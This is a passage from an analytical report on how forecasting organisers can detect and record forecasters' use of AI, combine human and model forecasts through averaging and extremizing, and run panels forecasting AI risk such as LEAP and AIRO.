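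In *Rationales and AI*, its guide for forecasters, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (now closed) encouraged people to use AI but told them to check the AI's facts, credit the model and keep their own perspective.

In its 2026 bot tournaments, Metaculus requires each bot to post its reasoning with every forecast, staff may inspect the code, and prize winners must complete a survey about how their bots work. Someone who types a chatbot's answer into the site by hand has no such duties, although the organiser needs to know about the copied forecast just as much.

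An organiser could look for undisclosed copying by asking the leading models the same questions. Someone who stays within two percentage points of one model across a hundred questions has probably copied it. But copiers can make the match much less obvious by randomly changing their forecasts by about five points, which worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0025. Partial reliance is even harder to detect, because a person who has read the same news as the model may reach a similar answer on their own.

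If an organiser bans AI but can't detect it, the people who obey are at a disadvantage. In the invented crowd with independent errors from the first section, a forecaster who gives the model the best weight has an error variance of 0.20, compared with 1 for someone who works alone. If errors follow a bell curve, the forecaster who breaks the ban will be closer to the right probability than the one who obeys it on about 73% of questions. Rule-breakers will take most of the prizes, and if the organiser gives more weight to people with good records, they will also have more influence on the aggregate. They won't admit to using a model, so the organiser will treat their forecasts as independent of it.

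Banning AI only until people have submitted a blind forecast asks less of them than a full ban, but it is no easier to enforce, so the organiser should make sure nobody gains by cheating. If the blind forecast counts towards a prize for accuracy, forecasters have a reason to look at a model first. Scoring it against the model would make this worse, since most honest blind forecasts would lose. A flat fee for the blind forecast removes the incentive, but people may then try less hard, as the lottery group in Karger and colleagues' first study apparently did. Adding a bonus for revised forecasts that improve on the model should help, because research for the blind forecast also helps people earn the bonus.

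### What to ask forecasters to record

Research institutions are already working out how people should report their AI use. The World Conference on Research Integrity (2026) is consulting on a global standard for reporting which AI tools people used and for which tasks. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing* lets conference reviewers use AI but requires them to describe on the review form how and how much they used it. *AI LLM policy* asks people who evaluate research to link to their AI chats and discourages them from using AI for their ratings and predictions.

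A forecasting organiser needs more detail about numbers than these policies ask for, and less about who wrote the text. The form should take a minute or two per question.

| What to ask | How the organiser can use it |
|---|---|
| Which model, crowd or market forecasts did you see before your first answer? | To separate blind forecasts from the rest |
| Which model and version did you use, when, and did it search the web? | To find people who relied on the same source |
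| What probability did it give? | To calculate the weight on advice and the copying benchmark |
| Did it find sources, explain the subject, criticise your reasoning or give a forecast? | To compare different kinds of help |
| Which fact or argument changed your forecast most, and where did it come from? | To count shared evidence once |
| Can you attach the conversation? | To check the other answers |

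Forecasters should fill in the form when they submit each forecast, before they forget which number came from where. They should be free to leave out the conversation if it contains private material. The answers must not affect anyone's pay or rank, and the organiser should promise this in advance, because people who expect a penalty for using AI will not report it. The organiser can check a random sample of the forms against the attached conversations to see how often people misremember what the model told them.

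## Combining forecasts that share information

Suppose five people each give an event a 70% chance. The best combined forecast is 70% if they all rely on the same evidence, but close to 99% if each has separate evidence. As with the two analysts in the first section, we cannot tell from the forecasts alone which answer is right.

### Mean, median and average log-odds

Three ways to combine forecasts are to take the mean, take the median, or average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 19%, the median is 10% and the average log-odds correspond to 12%.

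The methods differ most in how they respond to extreme answers. The single forecast of 60% pulls the mean far above the other four forecasts. If the lowest forecaster answers 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean and median barely change, but the log-odds average falls from 12% to 4%. An organiser who averages log-odds should therefore set limits, such as counting any forecast below 1% as 1% and any above 99% as 99%.

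None of these averages can be more extreme than the most extreme individual forecast. When people have separate evidence, the right answer often is.

### Extremizing

The organiser extremizes by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a formula of this kind from a model of how experts estimate probabilities, and applied it to data from more than 1,300 experts. The formula has only one parameter to fit, which makes it less likely to fit noise in the data.

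*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reasons for extremizing that Baron and colleagues gave in 2014. The first is that the probability scale is compressed near its ends. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, and two people misjudge it by the same amount in log-odds, one upwards and one downwards. They might answer 98% and 67%, whose mean is 82%. Averaging in log-odds instead gives 90%, so an organiser who does this has already dealt with much of this problem.

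The second reason is that each person has only part of the evidence. A sensible forecaster stays closer to 50% to allow for what they may be missing, but the group is missing less. Averaging the forecasts keeps everyone's caution. How much of that caution the organiser should remove depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

### How overlap determines the factor

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin, flips it and gets heads. Anyone who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If two people report 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, it is 4/5.

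A simple formula covers the cases in between. Suppose n people have equally good evidence with normally distributed noise, the noise has correlation r between any two people, and the event starts at 50%. The correct factor is then

a = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the equivalent number of independent forecasters from the first section. The table applies it to people who all answer 70%.

| Correlation r | Factor for five people | Combined forecast of five | Factor for fifty people | Combined forecast of fifty |
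|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98.6% | 50 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 95% | 8.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 87% | 3.2 | 94% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 75% | 1.4 | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 1 | 70% |

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar reach a similar formula by treating evidence as a pool of many small items that count for or against the event. Each person sees a share δ of the pool, and any two people have a share λ of what they see in common. With γ = n/(1 + (n − 1)λ), the factor is

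γ√((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)).

The factor applies on the probit scale, which resembles log-odds. If each person sees only a small part of the pool, the square root is close to 1 and the factor is close to γ. In this model, if people differ in how much they know, the average is more likely than not to need extremizing.

They tested the approach on 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 international events. They could estimate δ and λ for each event from the forecasts alone, because well-informed people tend to be further from 50% and people with the same information tend to give similar answers. Their aggregate had a better Brier score than the mean, the average log-odds and the probit average, and the mean did worst. However, the method treats agreement as a sign of shared information. If five people with separate evidence all answered 70%, it would return 70% instead of 98.6%.

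Only 23 of the 123 events happened. Extremizing away from 50% pushes low forecasts lower, which improves accuracy when most events don't happen. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with combining evidence.

The starting point matters even more for rare events. Suppose five people put an event at 5% when similar events happen 1% of the time. With a factor of 2, extremizing away from 50% gives 0.3%, but extremizing away from the base rate of 1% gives about 22%. Using the base rate is right if the five have separate reasons for thinking the event more likely than usual. Using 50% treats their forecasts as evidence against the event, although all five put its probability above the base rate.

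Satopää and colleagues also report that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. Team members have already exchanged evidence, so each forecast reflects most of what the group knows. Averages also seemed to need less extremizing when forecasters rated their own expertise higher. This fits the model only if experts also have more evidence in common, because greater knowledge by itself calls for more extremizing.

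### A factor for unknown overlap

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a formula that works tolerably well however much the forecasters' information overlaps. They assume roughly that each person's evidence is worth less once the others' evidence is known. Some such assumption is necessary because, if two people each hold half of a password and neither half reveals anything alone, no formula can recover the password from their two forecasts of 50%.

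Their rule multiplies the distance between the mean forecast and the prior, which is the forecast people would make without their private evidence. The factor is 1.29 for two people and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the group grows. They note that this agrees with earlier empirical findings by Satopää and Ungar. For five forecasts of 70% and a prior of 50%, the rule gives 50 + 1.53 × 20, or about 81%.

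The factor is moderate because it has to suit opposite situations. If five people each see one independent part of a quantity, and the parts add up to the whole, the best factor is 5. If they all see the same thing, the best factor is 1. A fixed factor of 5/3 does equally well in both cases, achieving 56% of the possible reduction in squared error.

The guarantees for five people are lower over the wider range of cases that Neyman and Roughgarden consider. Averaging achieves at least 34% of the reduction in squared error possible for someone with all the evidence, and their extremized average, which uses the prior, achieves at least 41%. If the prior is unknown, no formula can guarantee more than 36%, so there is little reason to try anything more complicated than averaging.

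The rule is designed for quantities of any size, so it can give impossible answers for probabilities. With a prior of 50% and five forecasts of 95%, it gives 119%. It works better for forecasts in the middle of the scale.

### When everyone starts from the same model forecast

Suppose the five people all saw a model forecast of 65% before answering 70%. The organiser should count the model's evidence once and then add what each person contributed. In log-odds, 65% is 0.619 and 70% is 0.847, so each person raised the forecast by 0.228. Adding all five shifts to the model forecast gives 0.619 + 5 × 0.228 = 1.76, or about 85%.

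If m is the model's log-odds and xᵢ is person i's, the formula is

combined log-odds = m + Σ(xᵢ − m).

This assumes that everyone saw the same model forecast and that each shift reflects evidence that neither the model nor any other forecaster has. It also assumes that people shifted as far as their evidence justified, which they may not have done. Suppose each of the five would have answered 85% blind, and each then gave the model a weight on advice of 0.8. They would also have answered 70%. If their evidence was separate from the model's, and the event's probability was 50% before any evidence, the correct combined forecast would be above 99.9%. The five revised forecasts are the same in both cases, so you would need the blind forecasts to tell the cases apart.

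The formula also treats every shift as evidence, so it adds up any mistakes along with the information. Satopää and colleagues distinguish two explanations for differences between forecasts. If people make separate mistakes in reading the same material, averaging cancels those mistakes. If they have different information, the organiser should add it up. The fifty-person example in the first section assumed the first explanation and this formula assumes the second, but real forecasts contain both mistakes and information.

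With many people, even a tiny shared shift can have an absurd effect. If fifty people read the same article and move from 65% to 66%, the formula gives 94%. A safer version is

m + k(x̄ − m),

where x̄ is the people's average log-odds and k is between 1, if all the shifts have the same source, and n, if they are independent. For shifts with correlation r, k is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). In the example with five people, a correlation of 0.3 between the shifts reduces the answer from 85% to 76%.

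Neyman and Roughgarden's rule needs a similar change. Once everyone has seen the model's forecast of 65%, it becomes their common starting point, so the prior is 65% instead of 50%. Five answers of 70% are 5 points above that prior, so the rule gives 65 + 1.53 × 5, or about 73%.

A factor fitted on blind forecasts will be wrong once people have consulted the same model. Suppose five people's blind forecasts needed a factor of 2.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. The next year, the same people see a model forecast of 65% before answering, and their shifts also have a correlation of 0.3.

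| All five answer | Correct combined forecast | Old factor applied to their average |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 70% | 76% | 87% |
| 50% | 31% | 50% |

In the first row, nobody adds information to the model's forecast, but the old factor still raises it from 65% to 80%. In log-odds, the error is always (a − 1)m, because the factor multiplies the model's evidence along with everyone else's. In the last row, five people with partly separate reasons have lowered the forecast to 50%. The old factor leaves it at 50%, although their combined reasons justify 31%.

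An organiser who has stored the blind forecasts can avoid this problem by continuing to apply the factor to them and including the model's forecast separately. The regression used earlier to test for added information can then also combine the forecasts. Its coefficient on the people's average log-odds extremizes that average, and its coefficient on the model's log-odds corrects the model's forecast. Both coefficients also account for evidence that the people and the model share.

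### Asking what other people will answer

When the organiser does not know what information people share, an extra question can reveal some of the overlap. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes asking each person to give an estimate and to predict the average of everyone else's estimates. The method, called pivoting, moves the crowd's average estimate away from the average prediction.

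Suppose a large crowd forecasts how many applications a grant programme will receive. A public model forecasts 200. People's private evidence points to 300 on average, but everyone gives the model a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 0.2, so their estimates average 220. Each person then predicts the others' average using the same weights, with their own estimate as their best guess of the others' private evidence. These predictions average 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 220, or 204.

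The crowd's average is 16 higher than people expected. The most cautious form of pivoting adds this difference to the average once, giving 236. If the organiser knows that people gave their private evidence a weight of 0.2, they can divide 16 by 0.2 to get a correction of 80, which recovers the full 300. In this simple model, the organiser can also find the weight by plotting people's predictions against their own estimates and measuring the slope.

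Pivoting works well with a public model forecast, as long as everybody knows that the others have seen it. But an organiser who displayed the forecast can subtract it directly. Pivoting would be more useful when people have consulted chatbots privately, but it may fail in that case. Someone who doesn't realise that the others asked the same chatbot may expect them to average 220 too. The difference is then zero, and pivoting changes nothing. People may also ask the chatbot what others will answer. If everyone gets the answer 230, the cautious correction moves the forecast down to 210, away from the private evidence.

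*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses a similar extra question when people choose between answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The organiser then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted. For example, when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who wrongly answer yes expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg answer no, but expect many others to answer yes. More people therefore answer no than the crowd predicted, so the organiser picks no even if most people answered yes.

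Suppose a model wrongly forecasts that an event will happen. 70% of people follow it, and the other 30% have evidence against it. If everyone knows how influential the model is, the followers might expect 90% of people to answer yes, and the others might expect 80%. The average prediction is 87%, but only 70% answer yes, so the method correctly picks no. If people instead consult the model privately and expect only 60% to answer yes, the method wrongly picks yes.

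The method also assumes that a surprisingly large minority knows something others don't. If the thirty people distrust AI on principle, it will still pick their answer. It works best for facts that some people know, so it is less suited to future events, whose outcomes nobody knows. It chooses an answer without giving a probability, so it is a poor substitute for a forecast that has to distinguish 5% from 30%.

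### Correcting a model before combining it

A model that habitually hedges or exaggerates needs correcting even if the organiser uses no other source. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits

corrected log-odds = c + b × (model's log-odds)

to questions that have resolved, which is the earlier regression with the model forecast alone. With c at 0 and b at 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. This is the same arithmetic as extremizing, but the reason is different. Platt scaling corrects one source's habits, while extremizing allows for evidence spread across several people.

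When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to its bots' forecasts from two quarters, their Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. The fixed formula in Alur and colleagues' forecasting system is another example. But not all models hedge. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 15 models answered without searching for news. For the ten that ran on their providers' servers, averaging the log-odds gave a worse Brier score (0.360) than averaging the probabilities (0.312). Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so those models were badly overconfident, and extremizing would have made their forecasts worse.

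The organiser should apply the correction before showing people the forecast. Suppose a model that tends to hedge gives 65%, and five people who know about this tendency each move to 70%. The formula for private shifts would count the same correction five times. If they see the corrected forecast instead, any shift they make is more likely to reflect something they know about the question.

### Learned combinations and weaker models

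With enough resolved questions, an organiser can estimate how much weight each source deserves. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the best weight for adding a second forecast f to an existing forecast g. For outcomes y, it is

the average of (f − g)(y − g) divided by the average of (f − g)².

The second forecast gets a positive weight only if it tends to differ from the existing forecast in the direction of the actual outcome. If it reliably differs in the wrong direction, it gets a negative weight.

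The test used 4,974 resolved questions with existing forecasts from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical methods. The best of four language models had a Brier score of 0.0946, much worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757 after recalibration. Yet combining all four models with the existing forecasts improved the score to 0.0732, a gain of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). On 1,173 later questions, the estimated gain was similar, but its interval included zero.

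The models added most where few people had taken part. Their combined weight was about 0.20 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the gain was close to zero, which fits the finding in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that models add very little to market prices. The models given these weights were open-weight and answered without search, so current systems may deserve more weight.

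When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first, the maximum possible gain from combining forecasts fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Models, like people, can therefore lose independent information when they see an estimate before answering. An organiser who wants to combine a model with a crowd should hide the crowd's forecast from the model as well.

Combining two weaker models can sometimes match or beat a stronger one. Peng and colleagues compared 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, they found a weighted pair of weaker models that matched or beat the group's best single forecaster. But they chose these pairs after seeing the test results. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% did as well or better than the best single forecaster with learned weights, and 6% did with a simple mean. They also split the data randomly, so parts of the same question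 could appear in both the training and the test data, which probably makes the learned weights look more accurate than they are. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model did not consistently improve the forecasts.

Models with unusual errors are often the most useful additions. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, the best combination of five forecasts per question used two from a specially trained open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate alone, but leaving it out made the combined score about 1.7 points worse per question. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made it less than 0.1 points worse, because each could largely replace the other. This combination was chosen from 101 possibilities using the same questions on which it was scored, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the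 exact gains.

Learned weights can also look better than they are. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a logistic regression on 15 models' forecasts scored 0.241 on 94 questions, compared with 0.313 for their mean. Most of this improvement came from avoiding overconfidence, since the regression barely beat answering 50% on every question. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights. The size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but not with its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, even the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance.

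Adding people to a group of models may vary its errors more than adding another model. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked people and language models whether news headlines were genuine. On a scale where 0 means that two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 means that they err on the same items, people averaged 0.39 and models 0.86. Adding randomly chosen people to a group of strong models made it more accurate, even though the people were individually worse. When the researchers also chose the models at random, the accuracy of a simple average of people and models fell between that of people alone and models alone. The results support including people for the variety of their errors, although the task was judging headlines rather than forecasting.

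The venture tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* is a reason to be cautious about combining forecasts. The best single model beat every combination tested, including the top three models, all 20 models, and all the models and people together. That is a demanding standard for a combination to meet, because nobody could have been sure in advance which model would come first.

### When there is little data to fit

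Most forecasting exercises have too few resolved questions to fit a reliable factor. Suppose the crowd's average is always 80% or 20%, and the correct factor is 1.5. After 50 independent questions, a 95% interval for the fitted factor would typically run from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the organiser could not be sure that extremizing helps. After 500 questions, the interval would shrink to between 1.3 and 1.7. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* makes a related objection, that extremizing adds a free parameter for someone to choose.

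In that situation the plain median of the blind forecasts is a sensible default. It needs no factor, prior or record of past accuracy. A typing error or one person's extreme answer hardly affects it, and readers can easily check it. An organiser can't adjust it after seeing which answer looks better.

Using the median loses accuracy if people have separate evidence. When the crowd's average is 80% and the correct extremizing factor is 1.5, leaving the forecast at 80% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.008. Extremizing to 89% when 80% was right worsens it by the same amount, so the choice depends on which mistake is more likely. If the forecasters worked separately and used different sources, a modest factor fixed in advance may be worth the risk. It probably isn't worth the risk if they read the same reports or talked to each other.

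The median works much less well on revised forecasts. If 26 of 50 people submit a model's forecast unchanged, the median is the model's forecast, whatever the other 24 know. The mean would move a little towards the others' forecasts. An organiser who has only revised forecasts should check how many match the model's forecast before relying on the median.

The organiser can move gradually from the default to fitted weights as questions resolve. For each type of source, Tiwari and colleagues give weights fitted to that type a share of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of its questions that have resolved, and give the rest to weights fitted across all sources. An organiser with no data could use the same rule, with the plain median in place of the weights fitted across all sources. The fitted formula would get a sixth of the weight after 10 resolved questions and half after 50. The number 50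 is a judgment, so the organiser should choose it before the first question resolves.

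## Giving forecasters access to AI in a tournament on AI risk

An organiser can replace a default formula with fitted weights only as questions resolve, and the main questions about AI risk will stay open for decades. Even then, the outcomes may do little to show whose forecasts were better. Suppose one group gives an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 2% chance and another gives it 6%. If no catastrophe happens, the groups will have assigned probabilities of 98% and 94% to what happened, a ratio of only 1.04. Later scores won't show whether a panel lost its independent information, so the organiser has to protect that information while collecting the forecasts.

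### The 2022 tournament and its follow-ups

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT. It asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters 59 questions about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then worked in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters, and finally saw another team's arguments. The institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions and gave prizes for good written reasons.

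The participants hardly converged. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some of the discussion seems to have been thin. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote that the organisers had spread people over too many questions, and that the debate had drastically diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined in.

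Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Their forecasts of extinction by 2100 differed eightfold, and their short-run record gives an organiser no reason to prefer one group's forecast over the other's.

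*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that was run as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, took part over eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

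The two groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues expect one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Short-run questions about AI are worth asking, but an organiser can't learn from their answers how much weight a model's forecast for 2100 deserves.

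A single aggregate describes such a panel badly. If half the members answer 0.12% and half answer 20%, the mean is 10%, while the average log-odds correspond to 1.7%. The result depends heavily on which formula the organiser chooses, and a reader who saw only one of these figures would not know that the panel was split.

The first forecasts may also not have been fully blind, because the tournament's background documents on AI listed earlier estimates of the risk. One participant, who had put extinction from AI at 22%, guessed that many others had anchored on two published figures of about 10%, because they saw these as the most alarmed position and didn't want to go higher. Someone else who read the documents counted seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The superforecasters had the same documents and ended at 0.38%, so the estimates can't explain the whole result, though they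 may have pulled both medians up. An organiser could test this by leaving the estimates out of the documents for a random half of the forecasters.

### A monthly panel of experts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks fewer questions at a time, with five or six in each roughly monthly survey (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The surveys began in June 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists see background information, past data and the rules for resolving each question, and they explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and anyone can win prizes for accuracy or good reasons.

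The paper's description of the survey procedure includes no rule about using AI, so panellists can presumably ask a chatbot whatever they like. The survey's timer stops when they leave the page, so the organisers wouldn't see how long they spent with the chatbot.

Everyone sees the same background material, so any error in it reaches the whole panel. For a question about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, the survey gave a past figure of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, and nobody knows what it would have been with the better figure.

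Panellists also know different things, which is partly why panels are useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave AI a 40% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Problem by 2030, when the panel's median was about 20%. The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland thought some of the other panellists might never have seen it. If everyone had consulted a model, most would probably have learned of the statement, and many forecasts might have improved. But the panel would then have relied on one claim by the head of a company that sells AI.

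Mayland also noticed that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, so that proof can't resolve the question before late 2028. Even after an event has happened, an organiser may have to wait years to score the forecasts.

Other LEAP forecasts were soon out of date. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds.

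In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 means the technology of the century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who responded both times, the average answer rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Much had happened in AI in between, and panellists were probably also using it more. Without a record of what each person consulted, we can't tell how much of the rise came from each.

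The wording of one LEAP question caused confusion. The pseudonymous writer titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that it asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, and the report first presented this as the experts' probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 36%.

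At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The institute corrected the report and maintains that its main findings still hold. The same confusion could distort a comparison between people and AI. If a model answers the literal question and people answer the one they thought they read, their forecasts will differ even with the same evidence. titotal suggests asking directly for the panellist's own probability and adding a separate question that the organiser can score.

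### Models' forecasts of AI risk

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made only by models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO takes the median forecast of four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. LEAP's experts had answered a similar question in May and June, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers for slow and rapid AI progress. The event in each row is a catastrophe in which AI kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

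| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, the models' forecasts are close to the experts' forecasts for rapid progress. Perhaps the models just predict faster progress, and their estimates of how dangerous it would be largely match the experts'.

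An organiser who wants to combine human and model forecasts needs to know how much of the models' answer came from people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each AIRO model chooses its own web searches and reads what it finds. The results of LEAP and the 2022 tournament are both on the web. The models' training data probably also included many older estimates. Human forecasts can in turn draw on the models', since a LEAP panellist can look up AIRO's figure before answering.

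Suppose the published human forecast is 2%, and the evidence a model finds for itself supports 10%. If the model averages the two in log-odds and gives the published forecast a weight of 0.7, it answers 3.3%. An organiser who averages that answer with a human panel's 2%, also in log-odds, gets 2.6%. The human view makes up 85% of this result, but the organiser thinks two separate sources roughly agree. Averaging the panel's 2% with the model's own 10% would have given 4.5%.

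AIRO's models didn't just repeat LEAP's number, since their 6% for 2050 is three times as high, but they may have drawn on higher estimates by other people. An organiser can partly check this by running each model twice, once with normal search and once with a search tool that blocks pages containing earlier estimates. The difference between the two forecasts shows the effect of estimates the model looked up, but not of any it learned in training.

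AI companies also have a stake in estimates of AI risk. A low estimate is useful for arguing against regulation, while a high one makes the technology sound powerful and may support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Companies also train their models in how to discuss such subjects, and their employees publish estimates that the models can access. For example, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%.

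The AIRO figures don't show any simple effect of the developer on a model's forecasts. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts averaged 6%, and Fable 5.1, which gave one of them, must have forecast at least 4.5%. Anthropic's two models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, therefore differed by a factor of at least three. Four models from two companies are too few to rule out an effect. An organiser should use models from at least three developers, preferably including one with downloadable weights, which anyone can rerun years later.

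Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on how the event is defined. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, but a 2% chance that one would kill a tenth of humanity. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a Delphi study with 272 experts, counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. A model that reads about all three definitions could easily use a forecast for one as a forecast for another.

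People also give different answers to questions that sound alike. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. In surveys connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the probability of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, apparently because the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages or gave different examples of probabilities.

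There is less evidence about how models respond to the wording of AI-risk questions. The clearest example is the ransomware question, on which most of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panellists misread the briefing. It would be wise to ask each model the same question in several forms, including odds, to see how much the answer changes.

Models may also be weaker on these questions than their general record suggests. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts don't think this is a real problem. He also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought models were still behind top superforecasters. LEAP's questions about slow and rapid progress are conditional, so people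 may still have something to add there.

### Choosing a form of access

The case for a complete ban on AI is stronger here than in most tournaments. Readers come to a panel like LEAP to find out what human experts think, and they want to compare the answers over several years. Some will distrust a forecast about the dangers of AI that was made with an AI company's product. But nobody can enforce a ban while people answer a survey at home over several weeks. An organiser who wants forecasts without AI could hold a supervised two-hour session with a fixed set of documents, and accept that people will do less research.

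Open access costs nothing and matches the way many experts already work. It suits an organiser who wants the most accurate forecast from each person and has no model forecast to combine it with. LEAP seems to have open access by default. The drawback is that nobody can later remove the model's influence from the answers.

If forecasters get access to AI only after making a forecast without it, the organiser has their forecasts from before and after. The experiments on Estimize support this order for access to other people's forecasts. It also helps when questions stay open for decades, because someone who learns in 2035 how good the models of 2026 were can go back and weight them accordingly. But asking for two forecasts takes more of the experts' time.

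By assigning access to AI at random, the organiser can measure how it changes the forecasts. This can be done immediately, even for a question about 2100, but the organiser can't tell from it whether the forecasts got better. Some people assigned no access will ask a chatbot anyway. If 30% of them do, the measured effect shrinks to 70% of the true one, and the organiser needs about twice as many people to detect it.

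The organiser could also keep the human and model panels apart and combine their forecasts at the end, as anyone can already do with LEAP and AIRO. This takes no extra time from the experts, and models can answer hundreds of conditional questions, which would tire people. For example, averaging forecasts of 2% and 6% in log-odds with equal weights gives about 3.5%. But we don't know whether equal weights are right, and the people may have consulted the same models on their own. Keeping the panels apart also means that neither can respond to evidence that only the other has.

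These approaches are fairly compatible. An organiser can take blind forecasts, show the models' forecasts to a random half of the forecasters, and keep a separate panel of models throughout.

### A protocol for 200 forecasters

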